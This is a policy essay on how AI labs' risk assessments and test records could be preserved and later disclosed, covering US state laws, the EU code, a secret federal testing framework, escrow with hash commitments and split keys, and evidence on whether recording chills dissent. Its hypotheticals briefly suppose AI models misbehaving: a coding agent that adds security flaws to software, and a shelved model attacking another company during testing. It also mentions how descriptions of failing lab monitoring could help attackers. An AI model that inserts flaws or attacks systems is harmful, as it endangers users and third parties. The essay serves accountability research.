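Unlike the state laws, Article 54 of the Act requires most labs based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years after the model enters the market. This requirement covers companies that refused to sign the code. It puts a copy outside the lab's head office, although the representative acts for the lab and may be its subsidiary.

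The code sets no fines, but the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table compares the code with the American rules.

| Rule | What the lab keeps | For how long | Who has a stated right to read it | Penalty for not keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety protocol, test records, audit reports | While available, plus 5 years | Attorney general, except the test records | Mainly a court order, unless harm or imminent danger followed |
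| RAISE as first passed | Safety protocol, test records | While deployed, plus 5 years | State officials, except the test records | Up to $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | No one | None stated |
| RAISE as amended | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | No one | None stated |
| EU code, evaluations and safeguards | Detailed descriptions | 10 years from market entry | AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
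| EU code, incidents | All relevant information gathered | 5 years | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Fines under the AI Act |
| EU code, key decisions | A record of them | Not stated | AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |

### The federal testing framework

The US government also wants to examine models before release but refuses to publish the terms. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked labs to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier plan allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. The order rules out mandatory licensing, though Mondaq adds that a company that refused access could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

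Officials finished a framework for this by the early August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that it was supposed to include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risks and nondisclosure. People who described the framework to Axios said it covers state-of-the-art closed models that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House went over a draft with several companies but had no plans to publish the framework.

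Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that the government might need to classify the tests but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework.

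Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public records law. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. On 1 September it sued four government bodies to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon produced 132 pages, but the AI researcher Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly".

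The group then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would withhold them all. The government's list, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), includes a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages naming the partners cleared to use a model before its release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the government had refused despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

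The government's grounds include national security, confidential commercial information and the privacy of presidential communications. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had filed his own request, told The Daily Signal that the agencies involved have no executive privilege. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the framework makes anyone keep the test results, or for how long. The government would probably refuse a request for the results too. It withheld the names of the cleared partners partly because they came from labs' confidential customer lists, and a lab's account of how its model could help attackers would be at least as sensitive. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that the secrecy makes it unclear which models the framework covers and whether labs can share them with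 foreign governments.

### Whether federal law could displace the state laws

A federal law can override, or preempt, a state law on the same subject, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where that happens. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and a voluntary testing programme is a weak basis for preemption because companies can take part in it and still obey state laws. Congress, however, could end the five-year rules and the reports on internal use in both states with a single statute, and unless it replaced them, only the European rules would be left.

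SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a lab and a federal agency. If the government put the framework's nondisclosure rules into such contracts, a lab might argue that it could no longer publish or report what California requires. Outsiders couldn't judge that argument without seeing the contract. New York's amended act has no such exception.

Both states may also let labs meet federal incident-reporting standards instead of the state's, if the federal standards are at least roughly as strict. New York still requires the lab to send the state a copy of each report, but California does not, so California's own files could have gaps.

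### A model shelved before release

OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, Reuters reported in September. The file on a shelved model would show later readers what the lab considered unacceptable, how close the decision was, and whether engineers fixed the problem in the next model or merely found a version that passed. Lawsuits tend not to uncover this kind of record.

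California's SB 53 hardly applies to GPT-6.1 Astra. Under the law, a lab "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, and lending it to outside evaluators doesn't count. If only OpenAI's staff and testers used Astra, the company didn't have to publish a report on it. Without a published report there were no redactions, so the law gave OpenAI nothing to keep. If OpenAI used the model internally and assessed the catastrophic risk of doing so, it had to send the state a summary. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers unreleased models, but here too the evidence of a violation would be in a file that OpenAI is free to delete.

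New York's first version, passed in 2025, would have done better because it counted a lab's own use of a model as deployment, except for developing or testing the model or complying with the law. If staff had used the shelved model for everyday work, the lab would have had to keep the test records until five years after they stopped. The duty would not have applied if they had only tested it.

SB 1047 left unclear how long a lab would have had to keep test records for a model it never released. The lab would have had to record its tests before using the model internally, and keep the records for as long as the model was available to customers or the public, plus five years. If the model never became available, a court would have had to decide whether the five years began immediately or never began.

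The European code has the same weakness. Samwald and colleagues expect labs to assess risks throughout development, but the ten-year retention period starts when the model enters the market, which a shelved model never does. Only the incident rule clearly covers shelved models, because its five-year period starts with the incident or the record. If a shelved model had attacked another company during a test, the lab would have to keep the records of the attack, but it might not have to keep the assessment that led it to shelve the model.

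Legislators could close this gap by starting the period when a lab finishes an assessment or decides against release.

### Harm that appears after twelve years

In another invented example, a lab releases a coding agent in January 2027 and withdraws it three years later. Before the release, a tester had warned that the agent sometimes added security flaws to software. In January 2039, attackers use one of those flaws to shut down several hospitals. A litigation hold could not have saved the record of the warning, because nobody expected a lawsuit before the attack. The table shows how long each rule would have protected the records, assuming the two abandoned versions had become law.

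| Records | Rule | Protected until at least |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted parts of the public report | SB 53 and RAISE as amended | January 2032 |
| Repeatable test records | SB 1047 and RAISE as first passed | January 2035 |
| Descriptions of tests and safeguards | EU code | January 2037 |
| The decision to release | EU code | No stated date |
| Records of the 2039 attack | EU code | January 2044 |

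Investigators would have a protected record of the attack but not of the decision that allowed it. The company could lawfully have deleted even the test descriptions two years earlier. The tester's warning would have had clear protection only under SB 1047, for seven years, and only if she had sent it through the company's formal channel.

The abandoned American rules would still have protected test records after twelve years only if the model had stayed in use for at least seven. Few commercial models are likely to stay in use that long. A model that anyone can download might, since the lab can't take it back. The American rules could then have protected its records for longer than the European rule does.

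A twelve-year delay is not unusual, and the best-known papers from tobacco and oil companies took far longer to become public. A five-year retention rule would have let those companies destroy most of the records that researchers now use.

### When only the regulator can read

There are good arguments for showing these records only to regulators. A lab can tell an official exactly how its monitoring fails without also telling attackers. It will probably write more frankly for a few readers who must keep its secrets. The EU's AI Office gets Model Reports with far fewer redactions than any lab would accept in a public version. An official who reads a report in the month of a release can also demand changes, which a historian can't. Regulators sometimes publish what they learn, too. California's attorney general, for example, published the number of incidents OpenAI had acknowledged.

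These benefits depend on the regulator receiving enough information to find a mistake. An official who had only a summary would have repeated the error that METR caught in Anthropic's account of its survey. California and New York have asked for summaries, and neither state's law gives the office that receives them an express right to see the full assessment.

Outsiders also need a way to check the regulator. Suppose an official reads the 4% estimate and accepts it without asking about the shorter test, and a serious attack follows. The official and the lab would then both have a reason to keep the file secret. The federal framework already has this problem, because outsiders can't judge whether the government's tests are good or whether it treats competing labs alike.

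Most reasons for secrecy also weaken with time. The 2006 tobacco order accounted for this by requiring companies to review their trade secret claims regularly. But neither state requires anyone to review a lab's redactions later, and the summaries on internal use remain exempt from public records law long after the models they describe go out of use.

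## Escrow: depositing documents now for release later

Current laws in California, New York and the EU leave a lab's confidential records with the lab or a regulator, and set no date for making them public. Escrow would add an independent custodian and a release trigger, and the lab would deposit its records while the events were recent. Software companies, archivists and cryptographers already use all the parts of such a scheme.

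### The terms of a deposit

Escrow is common in the software business. Suppose a hospital depends on a program from a small supplier. If the supplier went bankrupt, repairing the program would require its source code, the text that the programmers wrote, but the hospital has only the version that its computers run. The supplier doesn't want to give its source code to customers, so it deposits a copy with an escrow company. A contract among the three lists the events that would release the copy to the hospital. The supplier deposits a new copy with each major version. For an extra fee, the escrow company may check that nothing is missing by trying to build a working program from the copy.

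An agreement for a risk file would need the same terms.

| Term | Source code | A lab's risk file |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Code and instructions for building the program | Test results, drafts, estimates, dissents, the decision and an index |
| Deadline | Each major version | Before a model's release, or soon after a decision to shelve it |
| Custodian | A commercial escrow company | One or more bodies independent of the lab |
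| Who may read it | The customer | Investigators, then the public |
| Release trigger | Bankruptcy or the end of support | A date, a serious incident, a court order or bankruptcy |
| If the deposit is late or incomplete | The customer can sue for breach of contract | A fine, and an inspection of the lab's own systems |

A hospital that relies on software whose code is held in escrow has a reason to check the deposit and a contract it can enforce. Nobody has the same stake in a lab's risk assessments. A lab could deposit them voluntarily, but it could also stop when it had something to hide, and the public would have no contract to sue over. A law would therefore have to require deposits and name someone to enforce the requirement. California could also ask for deposits in a settlement with OpenAI, although that would cover only one company.

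The closest equivalent to building the program is for an independent person to recalculate the figures in the lab's final assessment from the raw results in the deposit. In the earlier example of a lab that reported a 4% risk, the checker would look for the records of all 20 hired attackers. This would catch a missing spreadsheet, but not the missing chat message in which a tester objected to the time limit.

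The deadline matters because a lab that deposits documents after an accident has had time and a motive to choose what to include. Fines could grow with each day of delay, and the custodian could publish a dated list of deposits so that anyone could spot a gap. The UCSF Industry Documents Library recommends a further penalty for companies that have to publish documents under a settlement. A company would have three months to finish its redactions. If it missed the deadline, it would have to hand over the unredacted documents and pay the library to redact them. A lab facing the same penalty would probably deposit on time to keep control of its redactions.

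### The Kennedy records board

When the release date arrives, parts of a file may still be dangerous to publish, and someone has to decide what stays closed. Almost thirty years after President Kennedy's assassination in 1963, government agencies were still withholding many of the records about it, and some of Congress's own files would have stayed closed until at least 2029. The US Congress's *President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992* took away from the agencies much of the decision about what to withhold.

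The Act presumed that every record should be public immediately. To postpone a release, an agency needed "clear and convincing evidence" of a harm on a short list, such as exposing an intelligence source still in use or endangering a living informant. For most of these harms, the agency also had to show that the harm outweighed the public interest. Agencies had 300 days to find and sort their records, and could not destroy or alter any. They had to fill in a standard description of each record, and the National Archives kept the descriptions in a central directory, including those of records that were still closed.

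A five-member board judged the agencies' requests to withhold documents. The president nominated the members after considering candidates recommended by associations of historians, archivists and lawyers, and the Senate confirmed them. Members could not be government employees or have worked on an earlier official investigation of the killing. At least one had to be a historian and one a lawyer, and all of them needed security clearances to read the disputed documents.

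In its final report, the Assassination Records Review Board called these powers "unprecedented". According to the report's chapter *The Standards for Review*, the Act allowed the board to uphold postponements only in the "rarest cases". The board could also release most of a page and replace a sensitive passage with neutral wording, which gives readers more information than blacking it out would.

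The President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992 required a published, unclassified explanation and periodic review for any record that stayed closed. Every record had to open after 25 years, in October 2017, unless the president certified that a specific harm outweighed the public interest. President Trump used this exception for thousands of records that year, and the government released most of them in stages up to 2025. The collection has more than 5 million pages, most of them open, according to the Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry on the act.

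A board for AI files could copy the presumption of release, the burden of proof and the clearances. It would need a biologist and a computer security expert as well as a historian. It should probably not copy the open-ended exception for the president, at least not without a limit on how often a president can renew a postponement.

The board for AI files would also have a harder job than the Assassination Records Review Board, which dealt with one event, the Kennedy assassination, and mostly with old papers. An AI board would receive new files every few months for as long as labs built models. The Kennedy board listed duplicates and referrals among its bottlenecks, with a referral needed whenever one agency's record contained another agency's information. Lab files would contain information from outside testers, customers and several governments, so referrals could easily take up much of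 the AI board's time.

### Proving that nobody has changed the file

A custodian keeps the lab from quietly editing the file later, but readers still have to trust the custodian. A *cryptographic commitment* lets them check for themselves that the file hasn't been changed.

A hash function is a public calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash, or fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash. A common function, SHA-256, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that start with 2cf24dba. The hash of "Hello", with a capital H, starts with 185f8db3, and the rest is different too. Nobody has published a practical way to reconstruct an unknown file from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two different files with the same hash.

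Suppose the lab completes its file on 3 March 2026, including the memo that gives the chance of a safeguard failure as one in ten. It adds a long random number to the file and prints the file's 64-character hash in a newspaper the next day. In 2040 the custodian opens the deposit, and a reader calculates the hash again. If it matches the one in the newspaper, this is the file that existed in March 2026. If someone has changed "one in ten" to "one in a hundred", or even moved a comma, the hashes will differ.

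The random number prevents people from working out a document's contents by guessing. Without it, someone who suspected that a short memo followed a standard form and contained one percentage could hash all hundred versions and see which one matched.

A match proves that the file existed by that date and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the contents are true or complete. The hash also doesn't force anyone to produce the file. If every copy disappears, readers will know from the hash that a file is missing, but they can't use it to find out what the file contained.

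A dishonest lab could also commit to two memos, one predicting failure and one predicting success, and later reveal only the one that proved right. To prevent this, the law could require a single numbered list for each model. The lab would hash each document separately, enter the hashes in the list and publish the hash of the list. The custodian could then release the list and one document, and readers could confirm that the document was in the original deposit and count how many others were still closed. Blacking out a name changes a document's hash, but if the lab hashes each paragraph separately, readers can still check the unredacted paragraphs.

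Staff could use the list to catch omissions. The lab would give the author of the one-in-ten memo a receipt with her memo's hash and random number. If the hash wasn't on the list, she could report this to the attorney general with proof of what was missing.

An auditor could also look for omissions by picking documents at random from the lab's own systems and checking whether they were on the list. If the lab had left out 5% of the relevant documents, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The same sample would almost certainly miss a single memo removed from a file of a million, so the receipts would still be necessary.

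The hash function has to protect against deliberate substitution. UCSF's specification for company documents includes an MD5 hash. MD5 is an older function that is adequate for detecting accidental damage, but since 2004 researchers have known how to create two different files with the same MD5 hash. A company that planned ahead could prepare a harmless version of a damaging memo with the same hash, then swap the two years later. Labs should use a stronger function, and custodians should publish new hashes made with a newer function before the old one becomes weak.

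### Three custodians out of five

If the lab encrypts its deposit, the custodian can store the file without being able to read it. But whoever has the key controls the release. A lab that keeps the key can refuse to open the file, and if one custodian has it, a single bribe or burglary is enough to leak the contents.

The lab can instead split the key among five custodians so that any three together can open the deposit, but no two can. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979. It works because many parabolas pass through any two points, but only one passes through three.

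Suppose the key is the number 7. The lab chooses two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and draws the curve y = 7 + 3x + 2x². At x = 0, y is 7, which is the key. Each custodian receives one other point on the curve.

| Custodian | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 21 |
| C | 3 | 34 |
| D | 4 | 51 |
| E | 5 | 72 |

Any three of them can work out the curve and find its value at x = 0. For A, B and C, the calculation is 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. A and B alone can't find the key, because for every possible key, some parabola passes through both of their points. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, which ensures that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

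Splitting the key among several custodians protects against both loss and theft. Suppose each custodian has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of losing its share before the release date. With five custodians, the key is lost only if at least three lose their shares, so the chance of losing it falls from 10% with a single custodian to about 0.9%. The same arithmetic applies to theft. These figures assume that the custodians fail independently, which they won't if they all use the same software or answer to the same government.

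Once three custodians combine their shares of a key, they can open everything it protects. A deposit should therefore use several keys, so that opening the record of a decision doesn't also open the details of a weapon test.

### Choosing the custodians

A regulator can fine a lab that deposits documents late, and it probably has secure premises and staff who understand the contents. But it may have approved the model, in which case the documents could embarrass the regulator as much as the lab. The EU's AI Office has a further problem, because its officials must delete data once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

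Courts routinely keep documents under seal and can punish a company that defies an order. But judges resolve disputes between parties, and no court has staff whose job is to receive quarterly files from companies that nobody is suing. A court would therefore be better at ruling on contested releases than at storing the documents.

A university library has the best reason to release deposited files eventually, since it exists to let people read things. But it can't fine anyone, depends on grants and endowments, and is a poor place to keep notes on pathogens. UCSF's archivists want companies to pay for an independent authority that settles disputes over redactions, and AI labs could easily afford to do the same.

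Auditors would know best whether a deposit was complete. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular independent audits of AI labs and recommends giving auditors secure access to confidential material, including training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. Only part of the audit team would see the most sensitive information, on the lab's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The public would get a redacted report, and the lab's board, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full one.

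Auditors would be less suitable as the sole custodian, because the file might show what they had missed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded papers about the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to labs, wait before moving between auditing firms and labs, and be paid in ways that make them depend less on the companies they examine. These measures would reduce the conflict of interest, but auditors would still want to protect their own reputations.

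No single custodian is good enough, but several together could be. A library could store the encrypted file, with a second copy somewhere else. The five key shares could go to a regulator, a court official, the library, an audit body and a university abroad. The holders have to be independent of each other. For example, California could put pressure on all three holders if shares went to a California regulator, a California court and UCSF, which is part of the state's university system. The lab could have a share in place of one of the others, since it could neither open the deposit nor block its release alone. The lab should not run the store itself, the way British American Tobacco did at Guildford.

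### Choosing the trigger

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Nobody has to prove harm or wrongdoing | Can be too early for dangerous details and too late for victims |
| Serious incident | Opens the file while those involved can still explain it | The lab may deny that the incident qualifies or that its model was responsible |
| Court order | A judge hears both sides | Somebody has to bring a case |
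| Bankruptcy | Saves the file when nobody is left to look after it | The bankruptcy court may refuse to enforce it |

The fixed date should be the default because it is the only one of these triggers that reliably releases the files on models that never hurt anyone. Five years might be enough for most records of decisions. The US Federal Reserve waits about that long before publishing transcripts of its meetings.

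After an incident, the escrow holder should release the documents early, but to investigators first, since the weakness that caused the harm may still exist. Somebody other than the lab has to decide whether an incident qualifies. The threshold also has to be lower than California's for a critical safety incident, which even the attack on Hugging Face might not have met.

A court order releasing the escrowed copy is valuable mainly once the lab's own copy is gone, because until then plaintiffs can request the lab's copy in discovery. The law would have to make clear that depositing a privileged memo doesn't waive the privilege, or the lab's lawyers would have good reason to keep such memos out of escrow. The law could also set a later date for opening them, as the Purdue settlement did for some of the company's legal advice.

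Bankruptcy is the least certain trigger. American law often refuses to enforce contract terms that take something away from a company just because it filed for bankruptcy, so the duty should be in a statute, not only in a contract. The custodian would at least already have the documents, whereas the public's access to Purdue's files depended on creditors negotiating for them twice.

### The cryptographic weaknesses withheld in December 2026

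A recent case shows how these choices would work. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks on cryptographic algorithms, neither of which affected any system in use. But on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had "promptly" told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines", and they did not name the affected algorithms.

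There is good reason to believe the discovery is real. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it "new" and "valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, had briefed Whitehouse's agency, so his confirmation is not fully independent.

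It is harder to tell how serious the weaknesses are. On 2 December the NSA called them "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but the same day three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) also reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be right if the weaknesses are serious but hard to exploit. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reports that the labs have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

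A reader in 2040 might want to check whether the labs told officials "promptly" about the weaknesses that models found. VandeHei reports that the labs and the government had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. To judge the claim, the reader would need to know when a model first found each weakness, when a person understood the finding, and when the lab told officials. A delay of two days would be prompt, but two months would not. The labs may have a sound reason to keep these dates secret for now, because the dates could help a rival estimate how hard the weaknesses are to find.

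A cryptographic commitment would let the labs keep the dates secret but not change them unnoticed. On 5 December, they could have published the hash of a complete timeline without revealing anything to attackers. The joint statement contains no hash. The labs could still publish one, but it would prove only that the timeline existed by that later date.

The deposit should have at least two parts. One would contain the timeline, the internal assessments of how serious the weaknesses were, the list of people with access and the correspondence with the government, and the other would contain the method. The first part could probably be released a year or two after the world's important systems have switched to newer cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, though many organisations will take longer.

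The method would have to stay in escrow for longer. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. Someone who recorded a hospital's traffic in 2026 might be able to read it with a method published in 2032, even if the hospital had replaced its encryption in 2027. Release should therefore wait until the old traffic no longer matters, which for medical records could take decades. If another researcher published the same method first, there would be little reason to keep withholding it.

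Experts could check the sealed part before its release. The cryptographer Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. An improvement that makes an attack only somewhat faster is much harder to check. A machine-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

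The Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members include Green, could be a model for such a panel. It reviews advances in code-breaking and advises on how to disclose them. In November 2026 Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers separate findings about lattices, the mathematics behind many of the newer systems. When Anthropic published the findings, the group reported that the attack would need more computation than known attacks on the current standards. A similar panel could read the withheld methods and tell the public whether the labs had described the danger fairly, without revealing how the attacks work.

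In the same episode, the group's website had promised a statement before Anthropic released its findings, and people took this as a sign of disaster. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, complains that creating a body for careful communication became a source of rumours, and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. If a lab made escrow deposits only when it had found something alarming, every deposit would set off speculation, so labs should deposit documents on a regular schedule, even when they have nothing unusual to report.

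### When the government classifies a finding

The US government may soon have much more control over such findings. The NSA is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, and a right to see any significant code-breaking result first, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

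If the government classified a finding, a library without cleared staff could not lawfully hold it, and no contract between a lab and a custodian could force its release. A panel like the Cryptography Incident Review Group would probably lose many of its members, who include researchers in Singapore, Switzerland, France and Germany. Only a statute could give a board the power to read classified AI files and order their release, as the one Congress passed for the Kennedy records did.

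Much of the file should remain outside the classification system, because officials can normally classify only information that the government owns, produced or controls. A lab's memo about whether to release a model doesn't become classified just because the NSA is interested in it, though officials could argue that particular paragraphs reveal government secrets. The lab could put those paragraphs in a separate part of the deposit and let the rest open on the normal date.

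These files would also be evidence about the government. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and that its reasons for keeping this oversight secret are not entirely clear. A lab's deposit would preserve what officials asked for, what reasons they gave and whether the lab agreed. Those officials should not be able to keep the file closed on their own, so an intelligence agency should never hold more than one or two of the five key shares.

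### Findings that could help someone build a weapon

Organisations can replace a weak algorithm, but some biological findings may never become safe to publish. If a test transcript shows a model correctly explaining why an attempt to grow a dangerous virus failed and how to fix it, that explanation could still help a terrorist in 2060.

The lab could keep such transcripts in its own secure store and deposit only their hashes. The custodian would still receive the scores, the scoring rules, the estimates, the objections and the decision. If someone later questioned the scores, biologists with clearances could visit the lab, check that the transcripts matched the hashes and mark the answers again. They would publish the new scores but not the answers. If the lab had reported that the model failed 18 of 20 questions and the biologists found that it had failed only 11, the public would learn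 that the lab had understated the model's abilities.

Under this arrangement, the lab could lose the transcripts, deliberately or by accident. The law could let investigators presume that a missing transcript was unfavourable to the lab, without proving that anyone meant to destroy it. That is harsher than the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, but a lab that insists on being the only keeper of a document can fairly bear the risk of losing it. The lab could reduce that risk by keeping a second copy at another site.

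### The security objection

The best argument against escrow is that the archive would be a very valuable target for theft. A store of every lab's risk files would reveal which models can help with weapons, how their monitoring fails and which protections against theft don't work. It might also include ways to weaken encryption that banks and hospitals still use. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials already worry that China could steal the labs' cryptographic work. A library or a small state office would be much easier to rob than a lab. Even a 1% chance of a break-in each year would add up to about a 14% chance over fifteen years.

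Encryption would not fully protect the deposit. A thief could copy the encrypted files today and wait for someone to break the cipher, and nobody could retrieve the stolen copy. AI models have just found weaknesses in cryptography that experts had trusted. On this view, a responsible custodian would refuse the deposit because a theft could lead to many deaths, while the benefit would be a better account of past events.

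Some of this is right, which is why live code-breaking methods and dangerous biological details should stay out of any shared store. For those, a more complete history doesn't justify even a small added risk of theft, and a hash with later inspection provides most of the accountability.

The objection is much weaker for the rest of the file. An attacker gains little from learning that a manager dismissed a tester's concern in March 2026, or that the executives saw an estimate of 4% but not the earlier one of 10%. Readers need these records to find out what the lab knew. Descriptions of weak monitoring are more useful to an attacker, but they could have their own key and stay closed until the lab had replaced the monitoring system.

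Each lab's deposit could also be kept in a different place, on offline drives, rather than in a central store. For the most sensitive parts, the lab could split the file itself among five custodians instead of encrypting it and splitting the key. Each share would be as large as the original, so a 100-gigabyte file would take up 500 gigabytes in total, which is cheap to store. A thief with two shares would learn only the file's approximate size, however good code-breaking became, because Shamir's method doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve.

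A deposit can only add to the total risk of theft, so the case for escrow depends on keeping that addition small. The labs' own copies are already at risk, because they are on networks that employees and AI agents use every day and the labs largely police their own security. Defenders of escrow could cite this risk, but it supports better security at the labs more than it supports a second copy.

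A review board could weigh that risk for each part of a file, with the burden of proof on the lab. If the board agreed to keep a part closed, it would publish a short reason and review the decision after perhaps three years, by which time the lab would probably have replaced the model, the monitoring system or both.

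## Whether preservation rules would make labs write less down

Escrow and retention duties can preserve only what a lab has written, and critics of such rules expect labs to respond by writing less. Their objection has four premises:

1. If labs must keep their risk files, staff will expect hostile people to read them one day.
2. Staff will then put fewer doubts in writing, and labs will look for fewer dangers.
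3. Labs will make worse decisions about safety, because executives will hear fewer warnings.
4. The harm from those decisions will outweigh whatever later readers learn from the files.

A preservation rule would do more damage if it made labs test less than if it only made them write less down. A tester who worries about lawyers can still warn her manager by phone, and the manager can still fix the weakness. If the lab never runs the test, nobody learns of the weakness. The rule could also put the most careful lab at the greatest legal disadvantage. A lab that runs 500 tests and writes up every failure gives future plaintiffs a long list of dangers it knew about, while a rival that runs only 20 can truthfully say it knew of very few.

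A hypothetical example shows why a lab might choose not to run a safety test. Suppose the test has a 10% chance of finding a serious weakness. If it finds one, there is a 5% chance that someone gets hurt anyway and that the lab's own report adds $200 million to the damages. The expected legal cost of running the test is 0.10 × 0.05 × $200 million, or $1 million. If the test would save the lab only $600,000 in other ways, the lab would be $400,000 better off on average without it, even if the test might save lives.

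People at AI companies already worry about who might later read what they write, as Ilya Sutskever's disappearing email about Sam Altman shows. Fear of litigation can also distort research, as it did when tobacco companies' lawyers chose which scientific projects to fund. No retention law caused either, so the question is how much more cautious a new rule would make people about what they write down.

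Preservation rules could leave later readers with more warnings even if staff write fewer. Suppose a lab's staff now write 100 warnings a year, and a deletion schedule erases 80 of them before any outsider asks. If a retention duty led staff to write only 70 but preserved them all, later readers would have 70 warnings instead of 20. The effect on safety would depend on whether executives still heard the 30 warnings that staff no longer wrote down. If staff raised 25 of those in conversation, executives would miss five.

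Much of a risk file also doesn't depend on staff being candid. Test software logs what a model did even if the tester is nervous about keeping a record, so caution should affect written opinions more than test results, provided the lab runs the test.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence on how people behave when they expect others to read their words later comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had typed up the recordings and kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same with new ones.

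Greenspan had opposed publication, telling Congress he feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could test this prediction because they had transcripts from before and after the change, which the members had neither chosen nor expected.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied 72 meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee from 1989 to 1997. They tracked whether members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposals during the discussion, which happened more often than voting against him. They found that members became less willing to dissent once they knew that the public would read the transcripts. An earlier version of the study (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) found this both for interest rates and for the committee's "bias", its signal about where rates might go next.

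Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, counted the dissents in the same data, leaving out 1993 and members without a vote. Each period has 32 meetings and about 320 recorded opinions. The figures for presidents below are the paper's totals minus its figures for governors.

| Dissents | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governors, in discussion | 17 | 5 | −71% |
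| Presidents, in discussion | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Governors, in votes | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| Presidents, in votes | 19 | 11 | −42% |

Swank and colleagues doubt that the committee had less to argue about after 1993, partly because it departed from the direction it had signalled at its previous meeting eight times in the later period, compared with five times in the earlier one.

They think the real debate moved to informal meetings that nobody recorded. This would explain why the governors' dissents fell more than the presidents', since the governors share a building and can easily talk beforehand. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, wrote that Greenspan used to visit the governors before each committee meeting, then share his views with them at a board meeting the day before it. The presidents did not attend these board meetings, where Meyer said there was "a serious exchange of ideas".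 But Meyer arrived after the change, so his account can't show that the private talks were new.

According to Calomiris (2020), governors cast 208 dissenting votes from 1957 to 2013, but only four after 1993. Their rate fell from about 5.5 a year to one every five years, while the presidents' rate fell only from about 4.6 a year to 3.6. Calomiris believes members now settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Publishing transcripts may not fully explain the drop, because the committee already published its votes before 1993.

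If the debate did move out of the written record, critics of preservation rules have a good precedent. Under such rules, lab executives might still hear every warning, but to someone reading the records in 2040, it would look as if everyone had agreed.

### More conformity and more preparation

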